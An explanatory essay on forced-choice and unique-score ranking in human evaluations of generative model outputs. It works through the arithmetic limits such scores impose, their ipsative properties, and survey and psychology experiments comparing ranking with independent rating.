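# Forced-choice ranking in human preference studies of model outputs: what unique scores do to ratings and what the averages show

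## What raters are asked to do when every output needs a different score

Teams that build generative systems, which produce text, images, webpages or animations, often ask people to judge the outputs. In a forced-choice ranking study, a rater sees a group of outputs made from the same input and must give each one a different score (the unique-score rule). The researchers then average each system's scores and rank the systems by those averages.

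Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Agent Collaborative Paper-to-Page Crafting*, used this rule to test AutoPage, a system that turns a research paper into a project webpage. Each participant saw eight webpages made from the same paper, one by AutoPage and seven by other language models. They gave each page a different whole number from 1 to 10, leaving two numbers unused.

The 20 participants, undergraduate and graduate students, followed written instructions. They first browsed all eight pages and roughly ranked them in their heads. Then they gave the best page a high score, such as 9 or 10, and the worst a low one, such as 1 or 2. They gave the other six pages whichever unused scores seemed to fit, then moved on to the next group. The task took about two hours.

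Each number also came with a description. A 10 meant a professional, flawless page, and a 7 meant a usable page with minor visible faults such as misalignment. A 4 meant a chaotic layout that made the core content hard to follow, and a 1 meant a blank page or a server error. These descriptions apply to each page separately, so they can conflict with the rule that every page in a group must get a different score. If two models each produce a usable page with one misaligned image, both pages fit the description of a 7, but the rater can give a 7 to only one and has to move the other up or down. The advice about the worst page can also conflict with the descriptions. In a group with no broken pages, the worst may still be quite readable, yet a 2 means a fundamentally broken page.

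### Six ways to record one opinion

Suppose a rater reads four summaries of the same news article, A, B, C and D. The rater thinks A and B are equally excellent, C is mediocre, and D is useless.

| Response format | What the rater enters | Recorded | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent absolute rating, 1 to 5 | A 5, B 5, C 3, D 1 | The level of each summary | Differences too small for a whole point |
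| Full ranking with ties | A and B first, then C, then D | The order, and the equality of A and B | Levels and the size of the gaps |
| Full ranking without ties | A, B, C, D (or B, A, C, D) | An order for every pair | Equality, levels and gaps |
| Unique scores, 1 to 10 | A 10, B 9, C 5, D 1 | An order for every pair, and rough gaps | Equality, and part of the information about levels |
| Pairwise choice | A winner for each of six pairs | The direction of each preference | Levels and gaps, and equality if "no preference" is not an option |
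| Best-worst choice | Best A, worst D | The two extremes | The order of the middle two, levels and gaps |

An independent absolute rating is a score for one output against a described scale, and a rater may give the same score to any number of outputs. It is called a Likert rating when the scale has a few ordered points, usually five or seven. A tie is a judgement that two outputs are equal, or that the rater has no preference between them.

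Unique scores on a long scale fall between a rating and a ranking. The rater in the example can put D four points behind C, which a plain ranking can't show. But the single point between A and B is ambiguous. Another rater who did slightly prefer A would also enter 10 and 9, so a reader couldn't tell from the scores which rater had a preference.

One advantage of pairwise choice over ranking is that raters can contradict themselves. A rater who judges the pairs separately may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because a different quality stood out each time. A ranking cannot record such a cycle. The drawback is the number of judgements, since four outputs make six pairs and eight webpages would make 28.

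Best-worst choice is much quicker. Two clicks order five of the six pairs here, because the best summary beats the other three and the worst loses to the other three. But they leave B and C unordered, though this rater would have found that pair easy, and they impose a definite order on A and B, which the rater could not separate.

Training from human feedback also relies mostly on relative judgements. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers use people's preferences, often comparisons between two or more examples, to train a reward model that then scores a language model's outputs.

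### Problems the rule is meant to solve

Ma and colleagues had several reasons for giving up independent ratings, which record each output's level and allow ties. One was score clustering, in which many ratings fall on the same few scale points, often near the top.

In *Automating Multi-View Quality Assessment of 3D Annotation Layouts*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied arrangements of text labels around 3D objects, with lines connecting each label to a part. Three raters each viewed 3,216 layouts from five viewpoints, giving each view a score from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities. Of the roughly 241,000 ratings, 78.74% were a 4 or a 5.

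Clustering at the highest score is a ceiling effect, and it hides differences among good outputs. In the example of the four summaries, the rater who slightly prefers A to B may well give both a 5 on a five-point scale, because there is no higher score for A. These ratings would look the same as those from a rater who sees no difference. The unique-score rule reveals the slight preference, but it also forces the other rater to invent one.

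Ratings can also cluster near the top of a scale because most of the outputs are good. Yang and colleagues attribute the clustering partly to this, since few of their layouts were badly degraded. The average ratings still differed in the expected order. For each object, the researchers had one layout made by hand, one made by a rule-based program, and one made by disturbing the program's version, and these averaged 4.57, 4.26 and 3.72 respectively. However, the scale left less than half a point above the handmade layouts' average for anything better.

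Ma and colleagues also worried that raters differ in how strict they are and how much of the scale they use. They noticed wide variation of this kind in pilot studies, though they give no figures, and judged that it made comparisons of raw scores between raters unreliable. For example, one rater might give the four summaries 5, 5, 3 and 1, a stricter one 4, 4, 2 and 1, and a cautious one 4, 4, 3 and 3.

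A strict rater's effect on the results depends on the study design. If every rater scores every system, someone who marks everything a point lower reduces all the averages equally and doesn't change their order. But if different raters score different systems, a system can do badly just because its raters were harsh. The effects of differences in how much of the scale raters use are harder to avoid, because a rater who uses the whole scale has more influence on the gaps between averages than one who uses only two points.

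A ranking without ties removes both problems because every rater assigns the same set of ranks. Unique scores from 1 to 10 for eight pages nearly do the same, but each rater still chooses which two scores to leave out. Having more raters score each output also helps. Yang and colleagues allowed ties and measured agreement with a coefficient that counts differences in strictness as disagreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. The coefficient was 0.60 for a single rater and 0.82 for the mean of three.

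The remaining reason concerned order effects. A rater who scores pages one at a time may give the first an extreme score before seeing the others. Ma and colleagues therefore had participants view all eight pages before scoring any. The benefit comes from seeing the group first, so a study could keep that step and still let raters repeat a score. The team also ran a separate study with five-point Likert ratings, because their main format yields a ranking and no absolute measure of quality. AutoPage came first in both studies.

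### Three meanings of "forced choice"

Researchers use "forced choice" for several different tasks. In the webpage study, it means that no two outputs in a group may tie. In work with pairs, it usually means that the rater must pick one of two outputs and cannot answer "no preference". It can also describe a task without any comparison, where the rater must give a single output one label, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and cannot answer "unsure".

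Banning ties is similar to forcing raters to pick between two outputs. A rater who ranks four summaries without ties has in effect made six forced picks, one for each pair, which must all fit a single order. Evidence about guessing in pairwise tasks therefore applies fairly directly to the unique-score rule.

Compulsory labels restrict raters differently from unique scores. A rater who must label each summary can still call all four acceptable, but cannot decline to judge. Findings about people who would rather have answered "unsure" therefore do not necessarily apply to people who are sure that two outputs are equally good.

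### Recent studies with and without ties

Bans on ties are easy to find in user studies from 2026. *HARMONY* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that rebuilds a furnished room in 3D from one photograph. Sixteen unpaid volunteers each viewed 20 photographs, each shown beside six reconstructions labelled A to F and reshuffled every time. They ranked the reconstructions from 1, the best match, to 6. If a participant clicked a rank already in use, that rank moved to the new reconstruction, so participants could not enter a tie.

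HARMONY took first place in 67.0% of the rankings and had a mean rank of 1.54, far ahead of the next system at 3.26. Guessing could not plausibly account for a lead that large. At the bottom of the table, 3D-ReGen and VIGA had nearly equal mean ranks of 4.34 and 4.37. The volunteers may have found them equally poor and guessed, or they may have had clear but opposing preferences that cancelled out. Mean ranks cannot distinguish between these explanations, though a tie option would have helped to do so.

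Pang, Qing and colleagues (2026) used the same rule with three outputs in *CAST*. Their system copies the motion in a video onto an animated character, even one with a differently built skeleton. Eighteen participants ranked 20 sets of three animations and had to use each rank exactly once before they could move on. They were asked to combine fidelity to the original motion, naturalness, and faults such as jitter into one overall ranking.

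CAST won 63.3% of the first places. Of its two rivals, TopoCap took more first places (19.7% against 16.9%) but had the worse mean rank (2.26 against 2.21). Those figures imply that TopoCap also came last more often, in about 46% of rankings against 38%. If participants had named only their favourite, TopoCap would have finished second instead of third, which is a fair argument for collecting full rankings.

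After building their dataset, Yang and colleagues ran a user study that also banned ties. Twelve participants ranked three label layouts for each of ten objects. The researchers had picked five of those objects because their layouts had similar scores. For these five, the two closest layouts differed by an average of only 0.17 points on the five-point scale, but participants still had to rank one above the other.

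In contrast, Ling, Shuai and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, let evaluators declare a tie when outputs were "not reliably separable". PRISM generates human movement from written descriptions. Twenty evaluators with experience in computer vision or graphics compared it with two other systems, KIMODO and MotionStreamer, on 50 prompts, ranking three videos at a time on four criteria. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs and reported how often PRISM won, tied and lost.

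In comparisons with KIMODO, evaluators declared ties 36.1% of the time on motion quality but only 9.7% of the time on fidelity to the text. The evaluators and videos were the same in both cases, so a general reluctance to decide cannot explain the difference. The two systems probably produced motion of about equal quality but differed in how closely they followed the text.

In the motion-quality comparisons, evaluators placed PRISM's output above the other 43.7% of the time (its win rate) and below it 20.2% of the time, and the rest were ties. Without the tie option, evaluators would have had to turn each tie into a win or a loss. An even split would have raised the win rate to about 62%, but it could have been anywhere from 44% to 80%, and nobody can work out afterwards how people would have broken the ties.

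## What the rule fixes before anyone judges

Some effects of banning ties follow from arithmetic, regardless of the outputs or the raters. In the webpage study by Ma and colleagues, each rater gave eight pages eight different whole-number scores from 1 to 10. The lowest possible total is 36, from the scores 1 to 8, and the highest is 52, from the scores 3 to 10. The eight scores must therefore average between 4.5 and 6.5. With independent absolute ratings on the same scale, the average could be anywhere from 1 to 10.

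The rule also keeps the spread of the scores within narrow limits. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, is smallest (2.29) when the eight scores are consecutive, such as 2 to 9, and largest (3.20) when the rater leaves out 5 and 6. With independent ratings, it could be as low as 0, if all eight pages got the same score, or as high as 4.5, if half got the highest score and half the lowest.

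Once a rater has ranked the eight pages, their opinion of a page itself can move its score by two points at most. The best page must get at least an 8, because the seven pages below it each need a different, lower score. By the same reasoning, the second-best page gets a 7, 8 or 9, and so on down to the worst page, which gets a 1, 2 or 3.

### The clash with a worded scale

These limits apply regardless of how each score is described. If all eight pages are flawless, the highest scores a rater can give them run from 10 down to 3. At least one flawless page must therefore score 3 or lower, and Ma and colleagues describe a 3 as a mostly broken layout with most of the content unreadable. At least three must score 5 or lower, although a 5 means design faults that begin to affect reading.

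The reverse happens with eight blank pages. Because each page must get a different score, the lowest possible scores are 1 through 8, so at least one blank page gets an 8 or higher, and an 8 is meant for a high-quality page where everything works.

Real groups are rarely so uniform. When only some of the pages fit the same description, a rater might follow the wording for a few and depart from it for the rest, or ignore it and spread the pages across the scale, and the scores don't show which. An average of 6 therefore means that the system's pages tended to come a little above the middle of their groups, not that they fit the description of a 6, a page with minor clutter that is still perfectly usable.

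### Plain ranks and two spare numbers

In a plain ranking, the rater chooses only the order. If a rater gives k outputs the ranks 1 to k, the ranks always add up to k(k + 1)/2, so their mean is always (k + 1)/2. Their squares always add up to k(k + 1)(2k + 1)/6. Dividing that sum by k and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance (the square of the standard deviation), which is (k² − 1)/12. For eight outputs, the mean is 4.5 and the variance is 5.25, so the standard deviation is about 2.29, as it is for any eight consecutive scores.

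A reader can therefore work out a missing result. Participants in the CAST study ranked three animations at a time, so the mean ranks had to add up to 6. The two rivals averaged 2.26 and 2.21, which leaves 1.53 for CAST.

A rater who gives eight pages unique scores from 1 to 10 leaves two numbers unused. Each unused number can fall above the best page's score, below the worst page's, or in one of the seven gaps between neighbouring scores, which makes 45 possible patterns. Beyond the order of the pages, the scores record only which pattern the rater chose. A rater who finds one page far better than the rest and another far worse can enter 10, then 8 down to 3, then 1. A rater who finds the whole group strong can use 3 to 10 instead of 1 to 8, but that takes up both unused numbers and leaves neighbouring scores one point apart.

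The gaps between scores are hard to interpret because the rule requires any two pages to differ by at least one point. If a rater sees four equally excellent pages and four equally broken ones, the scores that separate the two groups most clearly are 10, 9, 8 and 7 for the excellent pages and 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the broken ones. Two equally excellent pages can then be three points apart (10 and 7), the same gap as between an excellent page and a broken one (7 and 4).

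Instructions can also create gaps between scores. A rater who follows Ma and colleagues' advice to score the best and worst pages first, and gives them 10 and 1, has to skip two scores in between. If the pages seem to improve in equal steps, each step should be about 1.29 points, but scores must be whole numbers, so the rater has to make one or two gaps wider than the others for no reason.

### Three panels of raters

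The system averages depend on how much the raters agree. Suppose three panels, each with 20 raters, score the same eight outputs, A to H. To keep the arithmetic simple, every rater uses the numbers 2 to 9.

In the agreeing panel, all the outputs are excellent, but all 20 raters notice that A is slightly better than B, B slightly better than C, and so on. They all give the same scores, so A's average is seven points higher than H's. Enormous differences in the same order would have produced the same averages.

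If a panel sees no differences between the outputs and ranks them at random, every system's average tends towards 5.5. With 20 sheets, chance would typically leave the highest average about a point and a half above the lowest, and more sheets would shrink that gap.

Half the raters on the divided panel think A is superb and H is dreadful, with the remaining systems evenly spaced between them, and the other half think the opposite. A gets ten 9s and ten 2s, B gets ten 8s and ten 3s, and every system averages 5.5.

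| Panel | What the raters think | Averages of unique scores, A to H | Averages of independent ratings, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | All excellent, with tiny differences in the same order | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | All 9 |
| Guessing | All excellent, with no differences | All near 5.5 | All 9 |
| Divided | Large differences, in opposite orders | All 5.5 | All 5.5 |

Unique scores have the advantage of separating the agreeing panel from the guessing one, while independent ratings in whole points give the same result for both. But the averages of unique scores barely separate the guessing panel from the divided one. The individual scores would separate them, because the divided panel gives A only 9s and 2s and the guessing panel gives it the full range. A study that publishes only averages leaves out that information.

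Every sheet in all three panels has a standard deviation of 2.29, but in two of the panels the system averages cluster around 5.5. The unique-score rule therefore stops each rater from clustering scores on a sheet, but the system averages can still cluster.

When raters give plain ranks, or consecutive scores like these, their agreement exactly determines the spread of the system averages. Kendall's W measures agreement among rankings. It equals 1 when every rater gives the same order and 0 when all the outputs have the same average rank. The standard deviation of the system averages is 2.29 times the square root of W, so it is 2.29 for the agreeing panel, 0 for the divided one, and about 1.15 for a panel with a W of 0.25. The relationship is slightly less exact when the scale has more numbers than there are outputs, because raters can then widen some gaps between scores.

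A small but consistent advantage can therefore produce a larger gap in average scores than a large but inconsistent one. Suppose that, in each of two pairs, the systems always rank next to each other and their scores differ by one point. If system P makes a slightly better page than system Q for every paper, P's average is one point higher. If system R makes a far better page than system S for 60% of papers and a slightly worse one for the other 40%, R's average is only 0.2 points higher (0.6 minus 0.4).

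Raters could correct some of this by using both spare points whenever R is far better. R would then gain three points on 60% of papers and lose one on the rest, for a lead of 1.4. With independent ratings, the large difference might be six points and the small difference one, which would give R a lead of 3.2. The gaps between unique-score averages also depend on which systems a study includes, so they would change again if other systems came between the neighbours.

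### Running out of numbers

So far, the raters have known the order of the pages before scoring them. But a rater who scores pages one at a time can run out of numbers. After giving a 9 and an 8, the rater has no whole number left for a page that falls between them, and after giving a 10, no higher score for a better page.

With eight pages and ten numbers, a rater who scores the first page before reading the others will probably have to change that score later or put some pages in the wrong order. Suppose the rater has no idea where the first page will rank and gives it a 5. Four lower numbers and five higher ones remain for the other seven pages, so the rater can keep the 5 only if three, four or five of those pages are better. Since the first page is equally likely to rank in any of the eight positions, the chance of that is three in eight. No other first score has a better chance, and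 a 10 has only a one in eight chance.

In *Cheap IR Evaluation*, Roitero (2020) looked for the same problem on a much longer scale. Crowd workers rated how relevant each document was to a search topic, using a slider from 0 to 100. They completed 7,059 tasks, each with eight documents shown one after another, and could give several documents the same score.

A worker who repeated a 0 or a 100 might have wanted a more extreme score. Such repeats made up 15,139 of the 49,413 judgements after the first in each task, or 31%. Some of those workers presumably meant to give the same score again, so Roitero made two narrower estimates. One, based on the documents' average scores across all workers, was that the later document deserved a more extreme score in 15% of the 49,413 judgements. The other, based on scores from an earlier experiment with no upper limit on the scale, was 9%. Lack of room in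 the middle of the scale was rarer. In fewer than 5% of possible cases, a worker had used two neighbouring numbers and then repeated one of them, perhaps because there was no number in between.

Roitero concluded that the limits of the scale had done little harm, since about 90% of judgements were unaffected. But these workers could repeat a score, and the unique-score rule would have ruled out all 15,139 repeats. They had 101 numbers for eight documents, so a shortage of numbers cannot explain most of the repetition. In 355 tasks, workers gave seven of the eight documents a 0. Across all tasks, 60% of scores were multiples of ten, so workers made far fewer distinctions than the slider allowed.

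These figures are probably higher than they would be for quality, because the workers were rating relevance. A document unrelated to the topic naturally scores 0, and repeated 0s outnumbered repeated 100s by more than five to one. Webpages made from the same paper would seldom all be worthless. Even so, many of these workers apparently saw no difference to record, and a longer scale only gives raters room to record the differences they see.

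People also seem to avoid extreme scores when they expect to judge more performances. In *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2012) asked 41 people to judge a gymnastics performance as bad, average or good. Of the 21 who expected to judge only that performance, 57.2% chose "bad" or "good". Of the 20 who expected to judge eight, only 25% did. Everyone judged the same performance first, so earlier performances could not have caused the difference.

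The experiment was small, but *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) describes the same pattern in other settings. Judges grading videos of oral exams gave good performances an A 11.5% of the time when the performance came fifth in the series and never when it came first. Unkelbach and Memmert propose that judges avoid extreme grades early on so that they don't contradict themselves later.

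Viewing the whole group before scoring, as Ma and colleagues required, should reduce both this caution and the overly extreme early scores that worried them. Unkelbach and Memmert cite preliminary evidence that waiting until the end of the series to judge removes the effect, though they warn that judges may form opinions along the way and not revise them enough.

### Scores with a fixed total

Psychologists call scores ipsative if they have meaning only in relation to the same person's other scores. Raymond Cattell coined the term in 1944 from the Latin for "self". *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures* (Clemans, 1966) defines a table of scores as ipsative if every row adds up to the same total. In a personality test, each row is a person and each column is a trait. In a study of generative systems, each row is one rater's sheet for one group and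 each column is a system.

The fixed total often comes from the scoring. Many personality tests ask people to rank the statements in a block by how well each describes them. *A Deep Learning-Based Latent Trait Model for Forced-Choice Personality Assessment* describes the traditional method, in which the top statement earns 1 point, the bottom one −1 and any others 0. Every block then adds up to zero, so nobody can score high on every trait. Scores from best-worst choices among model outputs would also add up to zero if assigned this way.

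Plain ranks fit Clemans's definition exactly, but eight unique scores from 1 to 10 fit it only approximately, because their total can take any of 17 values from 36 to 52. Independent ratings could produce 73 different totals, from 8 to 80. The unique scores are partially ipsative, as were most of the forced-choice measures in *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples that had both forced-choice and ordinary versions of a personality measure.

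Such scores leave out how much a person likes the options overall. Abdi (2022), in *Ipsative Data*, gives the example of two people who rank three occupations in the same order, although one would love to do any of them and the other dreads all three.

A fixed total can even reverse a comparison. Clemans made up scores on four attributes for ten graduate students. On the first attribute, one student scored 58 and another scored 50. For each student, Clemans then raised or lowered all four scores by the same amount so that they added up to 100. This changed the 58 to 23.5 and the 50 to 29.2, because the first student's other scores were also high and more had to be subtracted from each.

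The same reversal can happen between groups of webpages. Suppose a system makes a good page for one paper, but seven rivals make better ones, so its page gets at most a 3. For another paper, the system makes a chaotic page and its rivals all produce blank ones, so its page gets at least an 8. Its score rises by at least five points even though its page is much worse. Researchers therefore cannot use unique scores to show that a system does better on short papers than on long ones, or that this year's systems beat last year's from a separate study.

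Systems in the same group can still be compared, because raters put their outputs in order on every sheet. Abdi notes that ipsative data allow comparisons between the things people judged but not between the people. That is a serious defect in a personality test, which is usually meant to compare people, but a smaller one in a study meant to compare systems.

A fixed total also distorts the correlations between systems' scores. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, an analysis of a forced-choice test of what motivates people, gives the average correlation among k ipsative scores as −1/(k − 1), which is about −0.14 for eight systems. If all eight systems do well on papers that are easy to turn into webpages, independent ratings of their pages would tend to rise and fall together from paper to paper, so the correlations would be positive. Ranks of the same pages would be negatively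 correlated on average, which would wrongly suggest that one system tends to do well when the others do badly.

Better statistics may not recover the overall levels that forced choices leave out. In *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) used simulations to test a model that estimates people's traits from their choices between statements. When every statement described a high level of its trait, the estimates remained partially ipsative even in questionnaires that measured 30 traits. Such choices show the differences between a person's traits quite well but contain little information about their overall level. Ranking webpages has a similar problem, because eight excellent pages could receive the same set of ranks as eight poor ones.

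## Survey experiments on how ranking changes people's answers

The oldest direct evidence on whether people give better answers when they have to make distinctions comes from surveys about values. Nearly everyone approves of honesty, good manners and responsibility, so ratings of such qualities cluster near the top of the scale. Many researchers therefore preferred rankings, and some tested what difference the format made.

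### Thirteen good qualities in a child

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, included one such test in 1980. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities a child might have, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. A random third of the people rated every quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important" and could repeat a rating as often as they liked. The others picked the three most desirable qualities and the best of those three, then the three least important and the least important of all. This method is less strict than the unique-score rule because it leaves seven qualities tied in the middle, but everyone still has to give the same set of scores.

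In *The measurement of values in surveys*, Alwin and Krosnick (1985) found that ranking and rating gave a similar overall order of qualities but different relationships among them. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, an analysis of the same experiment, covers 973 parents, of whom 655 ranked the qualities and 318 rated them. The correlation between the two orders was 0.966. Honesty came first and acting "like a boy" (or a girl) came last in both orders, and no quality's position differed by more than two places between them.

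The levels differed much more. The ratings averaged 4.13 out of 5, and even the lowest-rated quality averaged 3.71. On the same five-point scale, the rankings had to average exactly 3, and the lowest-ranked quality averaged 1.84. Of the parents who rated whether a child acted like a boy or a girl, 24.8% called it extremely important, but only 3.4% put it in their top three when ranking. The rankings alone might therefore suggest that parents cared little about it.

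Rating and ranking also produced different correlations between the qualities. All 13 ratings were positively correlated, so a parent who rated honesty highly tended to rate everything else highly too. Parents who ranked could not do this, because only three qualities fit in the top group. As in any ranking, each parent's scores add up to the same total, which makes the average correlation negative, here about −0.08, even if no parent sees any conflict between the qualities.

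Sociologists had concluded from such rankings that parents lie along a line, with those who valued self-direction (curiosity, good judgement) at one end and those who valued conformity (obedience, neatness) at the other. In the ratings, these were two separate groups of qualities, and parents who rated one group highly tended to rate the other highly too, with a correlation of 0.68.

Both results may partly reflect the question format. When a statistical model explains rankings by a single underlying dimension, the fixed total of the ranks forces some qualities to one end and others to the opposite end, whatever the parents think. Ratings have the opposite problem, because parents who rate everything highly make unrelated qualities look related.

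Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion together explained 44% of the variation along the ranking dimension but only 27% along a comparable dimension in the ratings, which is evidence in favour of the rankings. If the ranking task had merely created the contrast between the two groups of qualities, education should not have predicted where parents fell on it. Parents apparently did differ in which group they put first, although many wanted both.

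### People who give everything the same score

Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, proposed that some people had avoided hard choices by rating every quality as highly and equally desirable. When they removed these people from the sample, the results from ratings were much closer to those from rankings.

*Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987), an earlier report on the same ratings, takes its title from Herbert Simon's term for settling on an answer that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Of the 468 people who rated the qualities, 9.8% gave all 13 the same score, and about 42% gave the same score to at least nine. People with less education varied their ratings less, which fits the idea that some found the task too much effort. Parents did not vary their ratings more than people without children, although the researchers had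 expected parents to care more about the topic.

In the full sample, the correlation between self-direction and conformity was −0.12. This was far from 0.68, partly because Krosnick and Alwin used a model that separated out each person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. They then removed people in steps, starting with those who had given 13 identical scores. After they removed everyone with eight or more identical scores, the correlation was −0.47, and the size of the link between education and self-direction had more than doubled, from 0.15 to 0.35.

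Part of the change in the correlation may come from how people were selected. Suppose people give two unrelated ratings on a five-point scale, with every score equally likely. The correlation is zero, but if a researcher discards everyone who gave the same score twice, it becomes −0.25 among the rest. Discarding people who gave eight identical scores out of 13 would have a weaker effect in the same direction. But this selection effect would not obviously explain the stronger link with education, so Krosnick and Alwin's account probably holds for at least some of the people they removed.

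People who give similar ratings to everything may not all be cutting corners. Someone who thinks hard about 13 good qualities may conclude that most are extremely important, and so give the same ratings as someone who wants to finish the interview. According to *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025), giving everything the same rating can be a valid answer when people like everything on a list. Krosnick and Alwin also acknowledged that low variation in ratings could reflect real preferences, and that people cut corners when ranking too.

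The same ambiguity affects ratings of generated outputs. A sheet with eight 9s could come from a careless rater or from one who looked closely at eight excellent webpages. Under the unique-score rule, both raters would give eight different scores, and the careless one would be harder to spot.

### Ranking first and then rating

Researchers can encourage people to make distinctions without forbidding ties. In the rank-then-rate procedure, people first rank the items, which makes them think about their priorities. They later rate the items and can give more than one the same rating.

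Beatty, Martin and colleagues, in *Improving Value Ratings*, tested this on 788 university students and 421 of their parents in four countries. Everyone rated nine values on a nine-point scale. One group ranked the values first, then did an unrelated task before rating them, to make them less likely to copy their ranking into the ratings. The table shows the share of people who gave the same score to at least five of the nine values.

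| Country | Students, rating only | Students, ranking first | Parents, rating only | Parents, ranking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 49.8% | 18.2% | 29.5% | 22.3% |
| France | 17.9% | 4.4% | 23.3% | 19.2% |
| Denmark | 30.4% | 12.0% | 21.6% | 18.4% |
| Germany | 45.8% | 14.1% | 15.2% | 14.5% |

Ranking the values before rating them cut the share of students with many tied scores by more than half in every country, although the French sample of 84 was too small for a clear result. It also reduced the clustering of ratings at the top of the scale. Among students, the average rating differed by a statistically significant amount in 17 of 36 comparisons, one for each value in each country. Among parents, only 4 comparisons showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 2, and the share with many tied scores hardly changed.

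Beatty and colleagues suggest that the warm-up helped students more because they had spent less time working out their values. They also suggest that the setting mattered, since students filled in the questionnaire in class, while parents did so at home and could read all of it first. If reading ahead had already made the parents compare the values, a formal ranking would have added little. Parents also had less room for improvement in three of the four countries, but this cannot fully explain the difference, because French students started lower than French parents and still improved.

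Ranking nine values takes time, so Beatty and colleagues suggested a shorter warm-up in which people pick only their most and least important values before rating all nine. In later experiments by mail with the general public, picking the two extremes first produced more varied ratings and less bunching at the top of the scale than rating alone. This held for lists of 9 and 18 values and for scales of 1 to 10 and 0 to 100. Ratings made after picking were also more strongly related to people's other answers.

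Ma and colleagues asked for a rough mental ranking before scoring, which was a similar warm-up. The results for students suggest that this step might have removed much of the clustering even without a ban on ties, but it is unclear whether people rating webpages would respond like the students or like their parents.

### Which format predicts other answers better

More varied answers are useful only if the extra distinctions mean something. In *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) tested this by having the same people both rank and rate 42 values. The participants also gave their attitudes towards 30 controversial issues and judged whether 74 kinds of behaviour were ethically acceptable.

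The researchers tested validity by measuring how well the values predicted these other answers. They chose 18 pairs in advance, each matching a value with an attitude that ought to be related to it. They also correlated the importance of honesty with judgements of 18 dishonest acts, for 36 correlations in all. Overall, the ratings predicted the other answers better than the rankings did.

Maio and colleagues then divided the participants into three groups by how many different ratings they had used. The ratings tended to be more valid than the rankings in the groups that used few or a moderate number of different ratings. If people who repeat the same few ratings were hiding real preferences, a ranking should have helped most with them. Most likely, many of these people had no further preferences to reveal, so they had to invent an order for the ranking. The ranking was also very demanding,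 since 42 values make 861 pairs.

This seems to contradict the General Social Survey, where background characteristics predicted the rankings better, but the two tests used the answers for different purposes. The survey researchers wanted to predict which of two groups of qualities a parent put first, which a ranking records directly. Someone's opinion of lying probably depends more on how much they value honesty than on how many other values they consider more important. Two people who care equally about honesty may rank it 3rd and 15th, because one of them also cares intensely about a dozen other things.

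Researchers studying generative systems can have either kind of question. To learn which of two systems people prefer, they need the relative position of the outputs. But to predict whether people will publish a generated webpage without editing it, they need to know how good the page is, and its rank against seven others is a poor measure of that.

*Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* reports a survey experiment on liberal democracy in which people compared values two at a time or rated them separately. The comparisons took longer, but they were more reliable and did better on tests of whether they measured what they were meant to. The long ranking in the study by Maio and colleagues may therefore have made relative judgements look worse than they generally are.

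### Seeing options alone or side by side

In the experiments so far, everyone judged a complete list, whichever response format they used. When people rate generated outputs independently, they often see only one at a time. Psychologists call this separate evaluation, and judging several options together joint evaluation. Switching between the two can reverse people's preferences even when the response format stays the same.

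Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and others saw only one, and all said how much they would pay.

According to the website Read the Sequences, students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for A or $20 for B, while those who saw both offered an average of $19 for A and $27 for B. The weak preference for A among students who saw only one could have been due to chance, but the change between the two conditions was far too large for that.

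Hsee argues that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Most students didn't know whether 10,000 entries was a lot for a music dictionary, but they knew that a torn cover was a defect. When they saw both dictionaries, they could tell that one had twice as many entries, and they gave this more weight than the cover. Neither set of prices was noise, because the students were responding sensibly to the information they had.

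In another of Hsee's experiments, 202 students priced two CD players. One had less sound distortion, 0.003% against 0.01%, and the other held more discs, 20 against 5. Students who saw only one player offered an average of $212 for the clearer one and $256 for the one that held more discs. Those who saw both offered more for the clearer one, $228 against $204. Hsee told other students that distortion ranged from 0.002% in the best players to 0.012% in the worst. Given that range, students who saw only one player also offered more for the clearer one, $222 against $177.

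People can judge a single option as they would in a side-by-side comparison if they know what good and bad values look like. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from an unfamiliar exam score. Each student saw one applicant. When students had no information about the exam, the average ratings were close together, at 5.13 out of 10 for an applicant with 1,100 points and 5.84 for one with 1,400. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages were further apart, at 3.04 and 8.30.

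The first ratings clustered because the students had no reference points, and spreading the ratings out didn't require a ban on ties. Seeing a few good and bad examples first could similarly help people who rate model outputs. A scale with descriptions helps less if they cover only obvious faults.

Easily noticed faults can even outweigh a clear advantage. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones, although the larger set included the same 24. People who saw both sets preferred the larger. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations*, describe their close replication of this research as mostly successful. Similarly, a thorough summary with one clumsy sentence could score lower than a short, tidy one that leaves out half the findings, because raters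 who see only the short summary may not notice the omission.

### From values to generated outputs

These experiments make it possible to separate the effect of limiting people's answers from the effect of changing what they see, which studies of generative systems often mix. In the General Social Survey, people saw all 13 qualities on a card whether they ranked or rated them, so the differences came from the limits on their answers. The students in Hsee's study could offer the same price for both dictionaries, so the reversal came from what they saw. A researcher who compares unique scores for whole groups of webpages with ratings of single webpages changes both conditions at once, so any difference in the results may not be due to the ban on ties.

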